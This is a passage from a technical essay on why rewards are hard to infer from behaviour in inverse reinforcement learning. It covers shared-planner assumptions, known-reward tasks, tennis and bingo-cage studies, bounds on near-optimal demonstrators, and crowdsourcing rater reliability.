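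The observer can rule out the sign flip here only because they know that $\beta$ is positive. If we replace $r$, $v$ and $\beta$ by their negatives, the formula still holds in both environments, and it would hold in any number of them. At the crossroads, the flipped student has $\beta = -1$ and $y = -2$, so the library is the worse option and the student tends to choose it. Knowing only that $\beta$ is positive still doesn't let the observer find the scale.

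If the planner can be anything, a lookup table that simply returns the observed behavior fits both observations with any reward. The change of environment therefore helps us infer the student's reward only if we already know how the student responds to that change.

### More experts and their limits

It is hard to tell by inspection whether two environments are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) provide a way to calculate it in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They combine the transition matrices and discount factors of both environments into one matrix and prove that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The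 condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The experts in the two environments may be the same person before and after a change in circumstances, provided that the reward stays the same.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards can't be identified, no matter how many experts are observed. This happens when part of the state changes regardless of what the demonstrator does. In the student's task, for example, the number of evenings left falls by one whether the student writes or rests. Friday comes either way, so a student who enjoys Fridays behaves exactly like one who doesn't.

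This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. In one experiment, wind pushed an agent around a grid, and the agent could not influence the wind. Observing four experts under different winds did not identify the reward, but it was enough to work out the best behaviour under a new distribution of winds. In general, the observed environments are enough to work out the best behaviour in a new one if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity fluctuates on its own, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues recovered the exact reward after assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and new investment.

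An observer can also identify a reward from experts with different discount factors, even in the same environment, if the experts' actions have sufficiently varied effects. But the observer rarely knows how patient each expert is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. This reverses Shah and colleagues' set-up, in which the planner is shared and the rewards differ. If the observer guesses the discount factors wrongly, there may be no reward that fits the experts' behaviour, which reveals the mistake. But there may also be exactly one reward that fits, up to a constant, and it may be wrong.

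In their experiments on a toy task with two experts, every pair of discount factors they tried, in steps of 0.01, had a reward that fitted the experts' behaviour. About 40 per cent of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, in this task and in two others. Each new expert adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown value for every state, plus a discount factor. Observing several people can therefore reveal part of the planner as well as the reward. But the observer already knew everything about the planner except each person's discount factor, so the result gives no reason to expect the same of an arbitrary planner.

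In the newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which environments an observer should choose. In a robotics laboratory, changing an object's friction or mass is easy, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their method first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most new information about the reward. They prove that the loss from acting on the learned reward falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. It assumes an expert who is optimal apart from randomness of a known temperature. For other experts, the guarantee includes an additional error proportional to how far they fall short of this ideal, so it is weak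 for a student with a strong planning fallacy.

### What counts as the same planner

Nobody has a formal definition of "the same planner" that would exclude the lookup table. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a shared planner can still map any combination of world and reward to any policy, so they keep the planner simple. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah said he couldn't write down a formal meaning. A planner that does one thing when a ball is on top of a vase and something unrelated everywhere else is technically still one planner. In his view, what matters is whether a simple or reasonable planner accounts for all the tasks. In the experiments, "the same planner" meant a single neural network, and such networks tend towards simple functions.

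Shah defended this by comparing it with the problem of induction. Someone who refuses to prefer simple hypotheses can't rule out an invisible god who will switch off the sun tomorrow. That is a fair reply to a demand for certainty, but it means that Assumption 1 relies heavily on a preference for simplicity, which has difficulties of its own. This preference also doesn't remove the sign flip, since minimising a reward is about as simple as maximising it. When Shah and colleagues trained the network and the rewards together with no further assumption, optimising the learned rewards earned almost nothing on average.

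Shah and colleagues raise another objection themselves. People probably plan in the same way for variations of one task, but they may use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different domains. The student who expects a 23-evening paper to take 14 evenings may know that dinner takes an hour, having cooked it hundreds of times. Suppose the student starts cooking at seven to eat at eight. An observer who assumes the same planner for both tasks will apply the error from the paper to the dinner, infer that the student expected cooking to take about 37 minutes, and wrongly conclude that the student wanted to eat at 7.37.

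The observer could allow the planner to underestimate papers but not dinners. This planner is still a single function of the world model, so it technically satisfies Assumption 1. But if the observer allows a separate rule for every task, the planner becomes a lookup table again. The assumption is therefore useful only if it limits the number of exceptions, and the observer can't determine that limit from behaviour alone.

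Choosing tasks involves a similar compromise. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments are too alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Moving the paper's deadline by a day probably leaves the student's planner unchanged but reveals little about the reward. A very different task could reveal more, but the student is also more likely to plan differently for it.

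## Tasks in which the reward is already known

If the observer has to guess the rewards on both evenings, the student who wrote on one and rested on the next might have been maximising reward, minimising it or following some other rule. Suppose instead that the observer knows the first evening's rewards. The paper was due at midnight and determined the whole grade, so writing had a reward of 6, resting 2 and tidying 1. A planner that minimises reward would have tidied, but the student wrote. The observer can therefore reject that planner for this evening and for any other evening on which the student plans in the same way.

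Shah and colleagues call this Assumption 2b: "We know what reward function the demonstrator is optimizing for *some* tasks." They add it to the assumption of a shared planner, because learning how the demonstrator plans in the known tasks is useful only if the demonstrator plans the same way in the others.

### Learning the planner first

The method has two steps. In the first, a neural network $f_\theta$ stands in for the planner. The observer feeds it the known tasks and adjusts its weights $\theta$ until its policies match the demonstrator's:

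$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{known}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w_i, r_i), \pi_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between two policies. The rewards can't change during this step, so the network has to represent any systematic mistake as part of the planner.

In the second step the observer freezes the weights and turns to a task $j$ with an unknown reward. Starting from a guess, they adjust the reward until the frozen planner produces the observed policy:

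$$\hat r_j = \arg\min_{r} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(w_j, r), \pi_j\big).$$

Suppose the observer knows that the student cared far more about last term's deadline than about evenings off, but the student rested for 16 evenings and handed the paper in late. A taste for leisure can't explain this, because the observer already knows how much the student values leisure. The student's planner must therefore produce late starts, for instance because the student expects 23 evenings of work to take 14. This term the student begins a scholarship application 14 evenings before it is due, and it takes 23. The observer keeps the planner fixed, attributes the delay to it, and infers that the student wanted the scholarship. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would have concluded that the student hardly cared.

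### What a known reward leaves open

With a shared planner alone, an observer can relabel all the rewards by any invertible map $\varphi$ and undo the map inside the planner. A known task with world $w_0$ and reward $r_0$ restricts this freedom. The relabelled planner must now return the observed policy when its input is the true reward, which requires

$$D\big(w_0, \varphi^{-1}(r_0)\big) = D(w_0, r_0).$$

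The relabelling must therefore keep $r_0$ unchanged or replace it with a reward under which the demonstrator would have behaved the same way. For the sign flip, this requires $D(w_0, -r_0) = D(w_0, r_0)$. One known task therefore rules out the flip unless the demonstrator would have done the same with the opposite reward.

Some tasks fail this test. If the student has promised to help a friend move house and has no other option that evening, they will go whether they enjoy it or dread it. A choice between two equally good cafés also fails, because the cafés are still equal after the observer negates their rewards. A known task is useful only if its options differ in reward and the demonstrator responds to that difference.

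Even then, the condition concerns only the reward $r_0$. Consider a planner that takes the best action when the rewards for writing, resting and tidying are 6, 2 and 1, and the worst action otherwise. It correctly predicts that the student writes on the first evening. On the second evening, when the true rewards were 1, 5 and 2, it also correctly predicts resting if we give it −1, −5 and −2. This planner therefore fits the known task and the observed behavior, even though the rewards we gave it for the second evening are the negatives of the true ones. More known tasks would require more exceptions in the planner, but no list of known tasks covers all of the infinitely many possible reward functions.

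This planner is implausible because it changes its behaviour for no reason at exactly the rewards the observer knows. The same objection applies to a curve that passes through every data point but swings wildly in between. Known rewards turn part of the problem into ordinary generalisation, where the observer fits a simple rule to examples and expects it to hold for similar cases. Without known rewards, no number of examples would let the observer distinguish maximising reward from minimising it.

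How well the observer can generalise from known tasks depends on how varied those tasks are. If every known task is a long paper, the observer learns that the student starts late, but not whether the student underestimates the work or gives too much weight to tonight's leisure. Either bias would explain the late starts on papers, but the two lead to different behaviour when the student has to watch 14 recorded lectures, one an evening, before an exam. The student knows how long this task will take, so a student whose only fault is underestimating work starts on time, while one who overvalues tonight's leisure still puts it off. The observer needs a known task of this kind before interpreting a late start on a task whose reward is unknown.

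### Anchor actions

When econometricians call rewards known, they usually mean that they have fixed the reward of one *anchor action*, often doing nothing, in every state. An observer who already has a planner can then use those rewards to work out the rest of the reward function. Under Assumption 2b, the observer instead knows the complete reward functions for some tasks and uses them to learn the planner.

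In the student's task of 600 states and two actions, the policy left one number missing per state. If the observer fixes the reward for resting in all 600 states, they have exactly the missing numbers. Rawat and Rust describe how to recover the rest when the discount factor and the demonstrator's beliefs are also known. Let $a_s$ be the anchor action in state $s$, and take the smoothed planner with $\beta = 1$. The choice probabilities give the difference in value between any action and the anchor:

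$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_s) = \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_s|s)}.$$

The anchor's own value follows from its known reward:

$$Q(s,a_s) = r(s,a_s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a_s)\big[Q(s',a_{s'}) - \log \pi(a_{s'}|s')\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the value of the next state. This gives one linear equation and one unknown per state, so the observer can solve for the anchor's values, then for all the others, and finally for the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the resulting reward is unique. The proof also covers anchors that differ from state to state, and cases where the observer knows only the average reward in each state. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply that average.

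A unique answer may still be wrong, because a false anchor produces a shaped reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust's extreme example sets the reward to $\log \pi(a|s)$. If the student writes 88 per cent of the time, the reward is −0.13 for writing and −2.12 for resting, and the smoothed planner reproduces the 88 per cent exactly. Every state then has a value of zero, so the student appears not to care what happens next. This reward is the smoothed version of the greedy explanation, which rewarded whatever the demonstrator did.

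Because the fit is perfect, the observer also can't use an anchor to detect a bias. Finding the reward uses all 600 extra numbers, so none remain to test the planner. To learn about the planner, the observer needs to know the reward of more than one action in some states.

### What tennis servers believe

Professional tennis is a real task in which the reward is almost known. Rawat and Rust cite it as a case where knowing the reward lets researchers identify what people believe. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses a crowdsourced database of professional matches and assigns a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. In a service game, the same player serves until one side has at least four points and a lead of two.

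On each serve, the server aims at the receiver's left, right or body. For each pair of players, Anderson and colleagues estimated how often a serve in each direction lands in and how often the server then wins the rally, allowing both to depend on the direction of recent serves. They used these estimates and the known reward to calculate the best direction at every stage of the game. For all ten pairs of top players, serving in these directions would have won clearly more games than the servers' own choices, so the servers were not choosing as well as they could. The table shows four of the ten pairs.

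| Server and receiver | Chance of winning the game as played | Chance with the best directions | Chance under beliefs that would justify the actual serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 65% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% | 58% |
| Nadal to Federer | 81% | 88% | 64% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 88% | 76% |

Because the reward is fixed, the shortfall must come from the planner. Anderson and colleagues divide the planner into what servers believe about their chances and how far ahead they look. They fitted three versions, in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. In each version, the server picks the direction they believe is best, apart from small random influences. The estimated beliefs had to fit both the directions and the outcomes of the serves, which limited how far they could be from the truth.

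The last column of the table shows the version in which servers plan for the whole game. In this version, Murray's serving would be justified only if his beliefs gave him a 58 per cent chance of winning a service game against Djokovic, when he really wins about 72 per cent. Anderson and colleagues rejected this version for almost every pair because it required such pessimistic beliefs. By a criterion that penalises extra parameters, planning for the point fitted best for four pairs, planning for the serve for three and planning for the game for one. For the other two pairs, a flexible description of the serving with no theory of choice fitted better than all three. Servers with correct beliefs would gain little by looking beyond the current point, so Anderson and colleagues blame wrong beliefs rather than an inability to optimise.

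This is the first step of Assumption 2b applied to real people, and knowing the reward did not fully determine the planner. For Nadal serving to Federer, the version that plans for the serve and the version that plans for the point fitted almost equally well. Some beliefs can lead to much the same behavior as foresight. For example, a server who ignores the second serve but believes that second serves rarely miss and are easy to return will behave much like one who plans for both serves.

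Even when a task's reward is treated as known, researchers have to choose the level at which to define it. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), a study of college players, notes that rewards in tennis form a hierarchy of points, games, sets and matches, and takes winning the point as the reward. But a server who wants to win the game and plans only as far as the current point behaves the same as one who plans far ahead but wants only to win the point. Whether this behavior counts as short-sightedness or as a preference for winning points depends on which level the researchers chose as the reward.

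Researchers also disagree about how badly professionals serve. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to what game theory predicts for players who serve unpredictably and well, while women's were somewhat less close. Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the influence of earlier serves. When they left this influence out, they could reject equal chances of winning the point in each direction for only two of the ten pairs. They also acknowledge that a receiver would adapt to a new pattern of serving, which would reduce the gains, and that only an experiment on court could settle the question. Even an observer who knows the right reward can infer a false bias if their model of the world is wrong.

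### When winning is not everything

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database to argue that winning isn't the whole reward. The study concerns how much risk servers take rather than where they aim. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often, while a safe one leads to more long rallies. Earlier work had found that professionals do not strike quite the best balance. Dupuy assumes that they optimise perfectly and asks what they would have to want. In the model, a server maximises

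$$P(\text{win the point}) + (b - 1)\, P(\text{win it in a rally}),$$

where $b$ is the worth of a point won in a rally relative to one won with the serve alone. If $b = 1$, only winning matters.

Dupuy estimated $b$ to be above 1 for 119 of 151 players. The estimate was significantly above 1 for 76 players and significantly below 1 for three. Without this taste for rallies, the share of points players win on their serve would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. This would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by about $33,000.

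One study thus assumes that the reward is known and concludes that the behaviour is a mistake, while the other assumes that there are no mistakes and concludes that the behaviour reflects a preference. Dupuy also offers evidence beyond the serves. Players often speak of wanting to enjoy the match, and they spend about 90 per cent of their practice on rallies, although servers win about 45 per cent of their points on unreturned serves. But rallies may need more practice than serves.

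According to Anderson and colleagues, raising a player's chance of winning each point by one percentage point raises the chance of winning a service game by at most about 2.5 percentage points, so a taste for rallies lowers that chance by roughly one percentage point. Better serve directions would gain the ten pairs between 6 and 20 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two studies look at different decisions, but it suggests that treating winning as the known reward is a small error here. The error might be large for amateurs, who have less to lose by playing for enjoyment.

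### Choices with set payoffs

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the reward instead of guessing it. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which students saw six balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and had to say which one. A particular letter was on two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B. A random device, such as a die, had chosen the cage, and the students knew the odds of each cage being chosen. The data included 257 students in California, some of whom could earn $10 for a correct answer in a randomly chosen round, and 79 in Wisconsin, who earned $20 for each correct answer in three randomly chosen rounds. Nobody learned during the experiment whether their answers were right.

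Suppose cage A had a one in three chance of selection and four of the six balls drawn carry the letter. The sample favours A by about 1.4 to 1, but the odds beforehand were 2 to 1 against it, so the probability of A is only 41 per cent and B is the better answer. A student who ignores the prior odds puts A at 58 per cent and chooses it. The payment makes a mistake about probability the natural explanation for this choice. Without it, an observer couldn't rule out that the student liked cage A or wanted to be wrong.

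Mu and colleagues measure such mistakes by letting each student's belief give its own weight to the sample and to the prior odds. Correct reasoning gives both a weight of 1. If $q$ is the student's resulting probability for cage A, the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R\,(1 - 2q)/\sigma\big)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for a correct answer and $\sigma$ the amount of noise in the choice. If $R/\sigma = 10$, the student who believes 58 per cent chooses A about 84 per cent of the time, and one who believes 41 per cent about 15 per cent of the time.

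The formula contains $R$ and $\sigma$ only as a ratio, so the scale of the reward again cannot be separated from the noise. The experimenter knows that the payment is $20 but not how much $20 matters to this student. Mu and colleagues also use the same formula for students who received no payment, and interpret $R$ as the satisfaction of being right. The payment therefore fixes the direction of the reward but not its scale, and knowing the direction is enough to find out how the student weighs evidence.

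On average, the students' chance of picking the right cage was more than 96 per cent of what it would have been with perfect reasoning, though some gave too much weight to the sample and others to the prior odds.

These experiments also show that a learned planner must represent a way of reasoning, instead of a list of responses, to transfer to new problems. The Californian experimenters had described each student by three thresholds, one for each prior probability they used, such as "choose A if more than four balls carry the letter". These thresholds and Mu and colleagues' weights are both learned models of human choice, but only the weights specify a choice for a different prior or a larger sample. The weights can therefore describe the same student in the second round at Wisconsin, which had seven balls and different cages. Mu and colleagues point out that their model is equivalent to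 a small neural network, and that fitting the model is equivalent to training the network to behave like a person.

It is uncertain how well the weights would apply to other tasks. Mu and colleagues consider the cages a reasonable stand-in for problems such as medical diagnosis. But the experiments used cages because the economist David Grether distrusted psychologists' results from verbal problems, in which people judged from a description whether someone was an engineer or a lawyer. If people reason better about balls than about descriptions, a planner learned from balls will overstate a doctor's skill, and the observer will mistake some of the doctor's errors for preferences.

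### Where the knowledge comes from

One objection to Assumption 2b is that it assumes what the method was supposed to learn. The observer can't tell from behaviour that the student wanted to meet last term's deadline, so they must have judged this in some other way. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption. Shah told Filan that the version with known rewards was "unrealistic in practice" and served mainly to build intuition.

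If the observer is wrong about the reward in the task where it is supposedly known, they also infer a false bias, which leads to false rewards in other tasks. Suppose the student didn't care about last term's deadline. The observer, convinced that they did, explains the 16 idle evenings by a planning error that doesn't exist, and then keeps that error fixed when inferring other rewards. When the student starts the scholarship application late because they don't want the scholarship, the observer concludes that they want it and misjudged the time.

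The best reply is that some rewards are much easier to judge than others. Rawat and Rust give chess as an example of a known reward, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. We can accept this without knowing anything about how the player thinks. Going through the student's month and saying which evenings were mistakes would be far harder. Under Assumption 2b, the observer makes the easy judgement in a few simple tasks and uses data for the rest. The observer can also check several known tasks against one another. If the planner is too simple to memorise them, a misjudged reward will tend to produce a poor fit, whereas a false anchor never does. This check fails if the observer makes the same mistake in every task, for instance by overlooking that the student enjoys working under pressure.

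Filan raised a different difficulty. We often know roughly what people want, but the method requires exact numbers. Paying people doesn't supply them, because $20 may be worth less than twice as much as $10 to the person who receives it. Filan's suggestion, borrowed from experimental economics, is to pay in lottery tickets. Suppose there are 100 tickets, one of which wins a prize worth $u$ to the student. Then $n$ tickets are worth

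$$\frac{n}{100}\,u,$$

so two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, however the student feels about money. The observer only has to assume that the student would rather have a ticket than nothing. As Filan noted, the supply is limited, since someone who holds all the tickets has won the lottery and has no use for more.

The design leaves the scale $u$ unknown, as in the bingo experiments, and it relies on the judgement that a doubled chance of the prize is worth exactly twice as much. If a student works much harder for the first ticket than for the fiftieth, the observer must count this as a bias, although the student might say that a lottery is fun because they have any chance at all. Tickets also measure only the payment. A student who earns them by proofreading may like or dislike the work, so the observer knows the whole reward only if the student is indifferent to proofreading.

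## Demonstrators who are close to optimal

Knowing even one complete reward is demanding, so Shah and colleagues also tried a method that needs none. It requires a shared planner and their Assumption 2a, that the demonstrator is "close" to optimal. People usually do something sensible for their goals, even if it isn't the best option. An observer who sees the student writing on the last evening can't tell how much the paper matters to the student, but can rule out that the student wants above all to avoid handing it in.

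Shah and colleagues don't define "close". Their algorithm uses the assumption only at the start, when it initializes the network that stands in for the planner to imitate an optimal planner. We need to measure closeness numerically to find out which false explanations the assumption excludes.

### How close is close enough

Let $V_r(\pi)$ be the total reward, measured by $r$, that a demonstrator can expect from following policy $\pi$. We rescale it so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1:

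$$S_r(\pi) = \frac{V_r(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} V_r(\pi')}{\max_{\pi'} V_r(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} V_r(\pi')}.$$

The demonstrator's *loss* is $\epsilon = 1 - S_r(\pi)$. On the evening when writing, resting and tidying were worth 6, 2 and 1, the demonstrator's loss is 0 for writing, 0.8 for resting and 1 for tidying.

Negating the reward swaps the best and worst policies, so $S_{-r}(\pi) = 1 - S_r(\pi)$. A demonstrator who loses $\epsilon$ under the true reward therefore loses $1-\epsilon$ under its negative.

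An observer might assume that the demonstrator loses at most $b$. If this is true and $b$ is below one half, the demonstrator's loss under the negated reward is at least $1-b$, which is more than $b$, so the observer can reject the negated reward. If $b$ is one half or more, the observer may not be able to reject it, because a demonstrator who loses exactly half has the same loss under both rewards.

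If the bound is false, the observer may pick the wrong reward. If the student had rested that evening, the loss would have been 0.8 under the true reward and 0.2 under its negative. An observer who assumed the loss was below 0.5 would then have rejected the true reward and accepted its negative.

Losing less than half is also a stricter requirement than doing better than chance. Suppose one of ten cafés serves good coffee, the other nine are equally bad, and a forgetful student picks the good one 40 per cent of the time, four times as often as chance. The student loses 0.6 under the true reward but only 0.4 under a reward for avoiding good coffee. The Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$ would favour the true reward if the student spread the other visits evenly, because the good café would be the most frequent choice.

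A *flat* reward, which assigns the same value to everything, satisfies every bound because all behaviour is optimal under it. Ruling out flat rewards isn't enough, because the reward in the greedy explanation isn't flat and also gives a loss of zero. Assumption 2a limits how many mistakes the demonstrator makes but doesn't require any, so it allows the explanation that a student who puts off a paper for two weeks likes putting it off.

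### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

Bounds become more informative when several people pursue the same reward in different ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal demonstrator with others whose maximum loss the observer knows. Suppose the best student works in the library, and another works in the café and loses at most 0.1 units of reward by doing so. The first student's choice shows that the library is at least as good as the café, and the bound on the second student's loss shows that the library is better by at most 0.1. The second student helps only because they act differently from the best student and the bound on their loss is small.

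Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of an optimal demonstrator in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. In the example, if the library student may also lose up to 0.1, the library could be better or worse than the café by up to that amount, so the observer no longer knows which is preferable.

Their method describes each demonstrator $k$ by an *occupancy* $d_k(s,a)$, the share of time the demonstrator spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The demonstrator's average reward is then the sum

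$$r \cdot d_k = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_k(s,a),$$

and the loss is the gap between this and the best that any occupancy $d$ could achieve. If the observer declares a bound $\epsilon_k$ for each demonstrator, the *feasible reward set* is

$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\{\, r \;:\; \max_{d}\, r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every demonstrator } k \,\Big\}.$$

For each alternative $d$, the condition $r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k$ is linear in the reward. Each demonstrator's conditions therefore define a region with flat sides in the space of rewards, and $\mathcal{R}$ is where these regions overlap. Standard linear programming software can search $\mathcal{R}$.

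Each new demonstrator adds constraints, so the set shrinks or stays the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if and only if the new demonstrator's loss exceeds their bound under some reward still in the set. This happens, for example, when the new demonstrator has a small enough bound and does things no earlier demonstrator did. A reward that gives the same positive value to everything the earlier demonstrators did, and zero to anything else, makes all of them optimal. Under that reward, the new demonstrator's loss would exceed their bound, so the observer can discard it.

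Kim and colleagues also prove two results about recovering the right rewards, which hold if all the declared bounds are true. Both limit how much the truly optimal policy can lose under any reward left in the set. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. Its limit is the distance between the mixture's occupancy and the optimal policy's occupancy, plus the average of the bounds for the demonstrators in the mixture.

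The other result requires demonstrators who together rule out every wrong reward, though none of them has to be nearly optimal. For each reward under which the truly optimal policy loses more than $\delta$, there must be a demonstrator who loses between $\epsilon_k - \delta$ and $\epsilon_k$ under some correct reward, and who gains less than the truly optimal policy does when we replace the correct reward with the wrong one. This demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward then exceeds $\delta + (\epsilon_k - \delta) = \epsilon_k$, which breaks the constraint. Finitely many demonstrators are enough for any positive $\delta$. But the observer has to know almost exactly how badly some of the demonstrators do, because a loose bound would exclude nothing.

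### Choosing a reward from the set

These guarantees don't rule out the flat reward, under which the truly optimal policy loses nothing. They don't always rule out the sign flip either, because the one-half threshold depends on rescaling every reward's returns to run from 0 to 1, while Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions.

The difference matters in large tasks. With 400 states and five actions, there are 2,000 state-action pairs. Suppose the true reward is 1 for one pair and 0 for the rest. Its negative, shifted and rescaled to satisfy the same rule, is 0 for that pair and 1/1,999 for each of the others. No demonstrator can lose more than 1/1,999 under this reward, so a bound of 0.1 doesn't exclude it, even if the demonstrator is perfect.

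Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule for choosing one reward from the set. They take a baseline policy, such as acting at random, that they assume is much worse than the demonstrators, and pick the reward under which the demonstrators' average lead over it is largest. The demonstrators have no lead under a flat reward, and if they beat the baseline under the true reward, they do worse than it under the negative of that reward. The extra assumption about the baseline settles the direction of the reward, and it may hold even if the demonstrators are far from optimal.

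The experiments tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which carries an agent from one square to another. A demonstrator who doesn't know a portal plans as if it weren't there. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one portal more than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The comparison method, *maximum entropy*, assumes the smoothed planner and finds the reward that makes all the observed behaviour most probable. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy lost under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

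| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with one demonstrator | Loss with twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

No demonstrator in the last two rows was any good at the whole task. The feasible-set method still combined their separate pieces of knowledge, while maximum entropy learned almost nothing from the additional demonstrators.

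In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool in 64 per cent of cases after learning from one demonstrator, and in 75 per cent after learning from all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

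The second comparison is somewhat unfair to maximum entropy. The feasible-set method had a baseline solution with "unknown" in every line, which gave it the information that "unknown" was bad. Maximum entropy had no baseline, and its demonstrators wrote "unknown" most of the time. If the five tools are equally common, each demonstrator gets four calls in five wrong, a loss of 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1. Assuming they are close to optimal would therefore favour the flip, so the direction must come from the baseline. Kim and colleagues used a bound of 0.1 for everyone in both experiments, which was a setting of the algorithm, not a measurement of anyone's loss.

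They also construct cases in which the older methods must fail. Suppose the library is better than the café. One student has a small bound and nearly always chooses the library. Many others always choose the café, but they have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing. The feasible-set method therefore learns only from the first student. Maximum entropy adds up the evidence from everyone, so with enough café-goers it rates the café as better by almost any margin.

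Methods that learn from rankings can fail even when every ranking is correct. Suppose the library is the best place for students to go, and an observer ranks three students above a fourth who goes to the pub. One of the three always goes to the library, and the other two go mostly to the café. Nobody has compared the library with the café, and the rewards for the three places must add up to 1. The rewards that best fit the three comparisons are 1 for the café and 0 for the library.

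The example against maximum entropy relies on fixing each student's noise level in advance, as a positive $\beta$. A method that could infer that the café-goers choose at random, or tend to choose what they like less, might avoid the error.

### Raters who beat chance

Methods of that kind exist for judgements instead of demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes when compiling patients' records, even if nobody has the correct answers. The algorithm estimates the answers from the observers' reports, uses them to estimate each observer's error rate, uses the error rates to improve the estimated answers, and repeats.

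The unknown answers correspond to the reward and the error rates to the planner. For yes-or-no questions this leads to the familiar ambiguity. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, give each rater $i$ a reliability $\theta_i$ between −1 and 1, so that the rater is right with probability $(1+\theta_i)/2$. If raters err independently, the share of questions on which raters $i$ and $j$ agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is

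$$C_{ij} = \theta_i\theta_j.$$

Three raters are enough to work out how informative each of them is, because

$$\theta_1^2 = \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}.$$

If $C_{12}$, $C_{13}$ and $C_{23}$ are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, then $\theta_1^2 = 0.64$, so the first rater's reliability is 0.8 or −0.8. Either the three raters are right 90, 80 and 75 per cent of the time, or they are right 10, 20 and 25 per cent of the time and the true answers are all reversed. Asking more questions doesn't help distinguish these cases. Bonald and Combes prove that the reliabilities are identified if at least three raters are informative and the average reliability is positive.

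*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common assumptions that settle the direction. Each requires being right at least half the time, and it can apply to every rater, to the raters on average, or to one particular rater. With two possible answers, being right more than half the time is the same as losing less than one half on average, so beating chance also means being close to optimal, unlike in the example with the ten cafés.

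Reward learning often uses comparisons, in which a rater says which of two items is better. The standard Bradley–Terry model is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options, and it treats all raters alike. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), it performs badly when their reliability varies. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each rater a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The probability of preferring item $i$ to item $j$ is

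$$P(i \succ j) = \eta\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(r_j - r_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The rater follows the reward $r$ with probability $\eta$ and $-r$ otherwise, so replacing $r$ with $-r$ and $\eta$ with $1-\eta$ leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Crowd-BT starts from each rater's performance on questions with known answers, which amounts to knowing the reward in some tasks.

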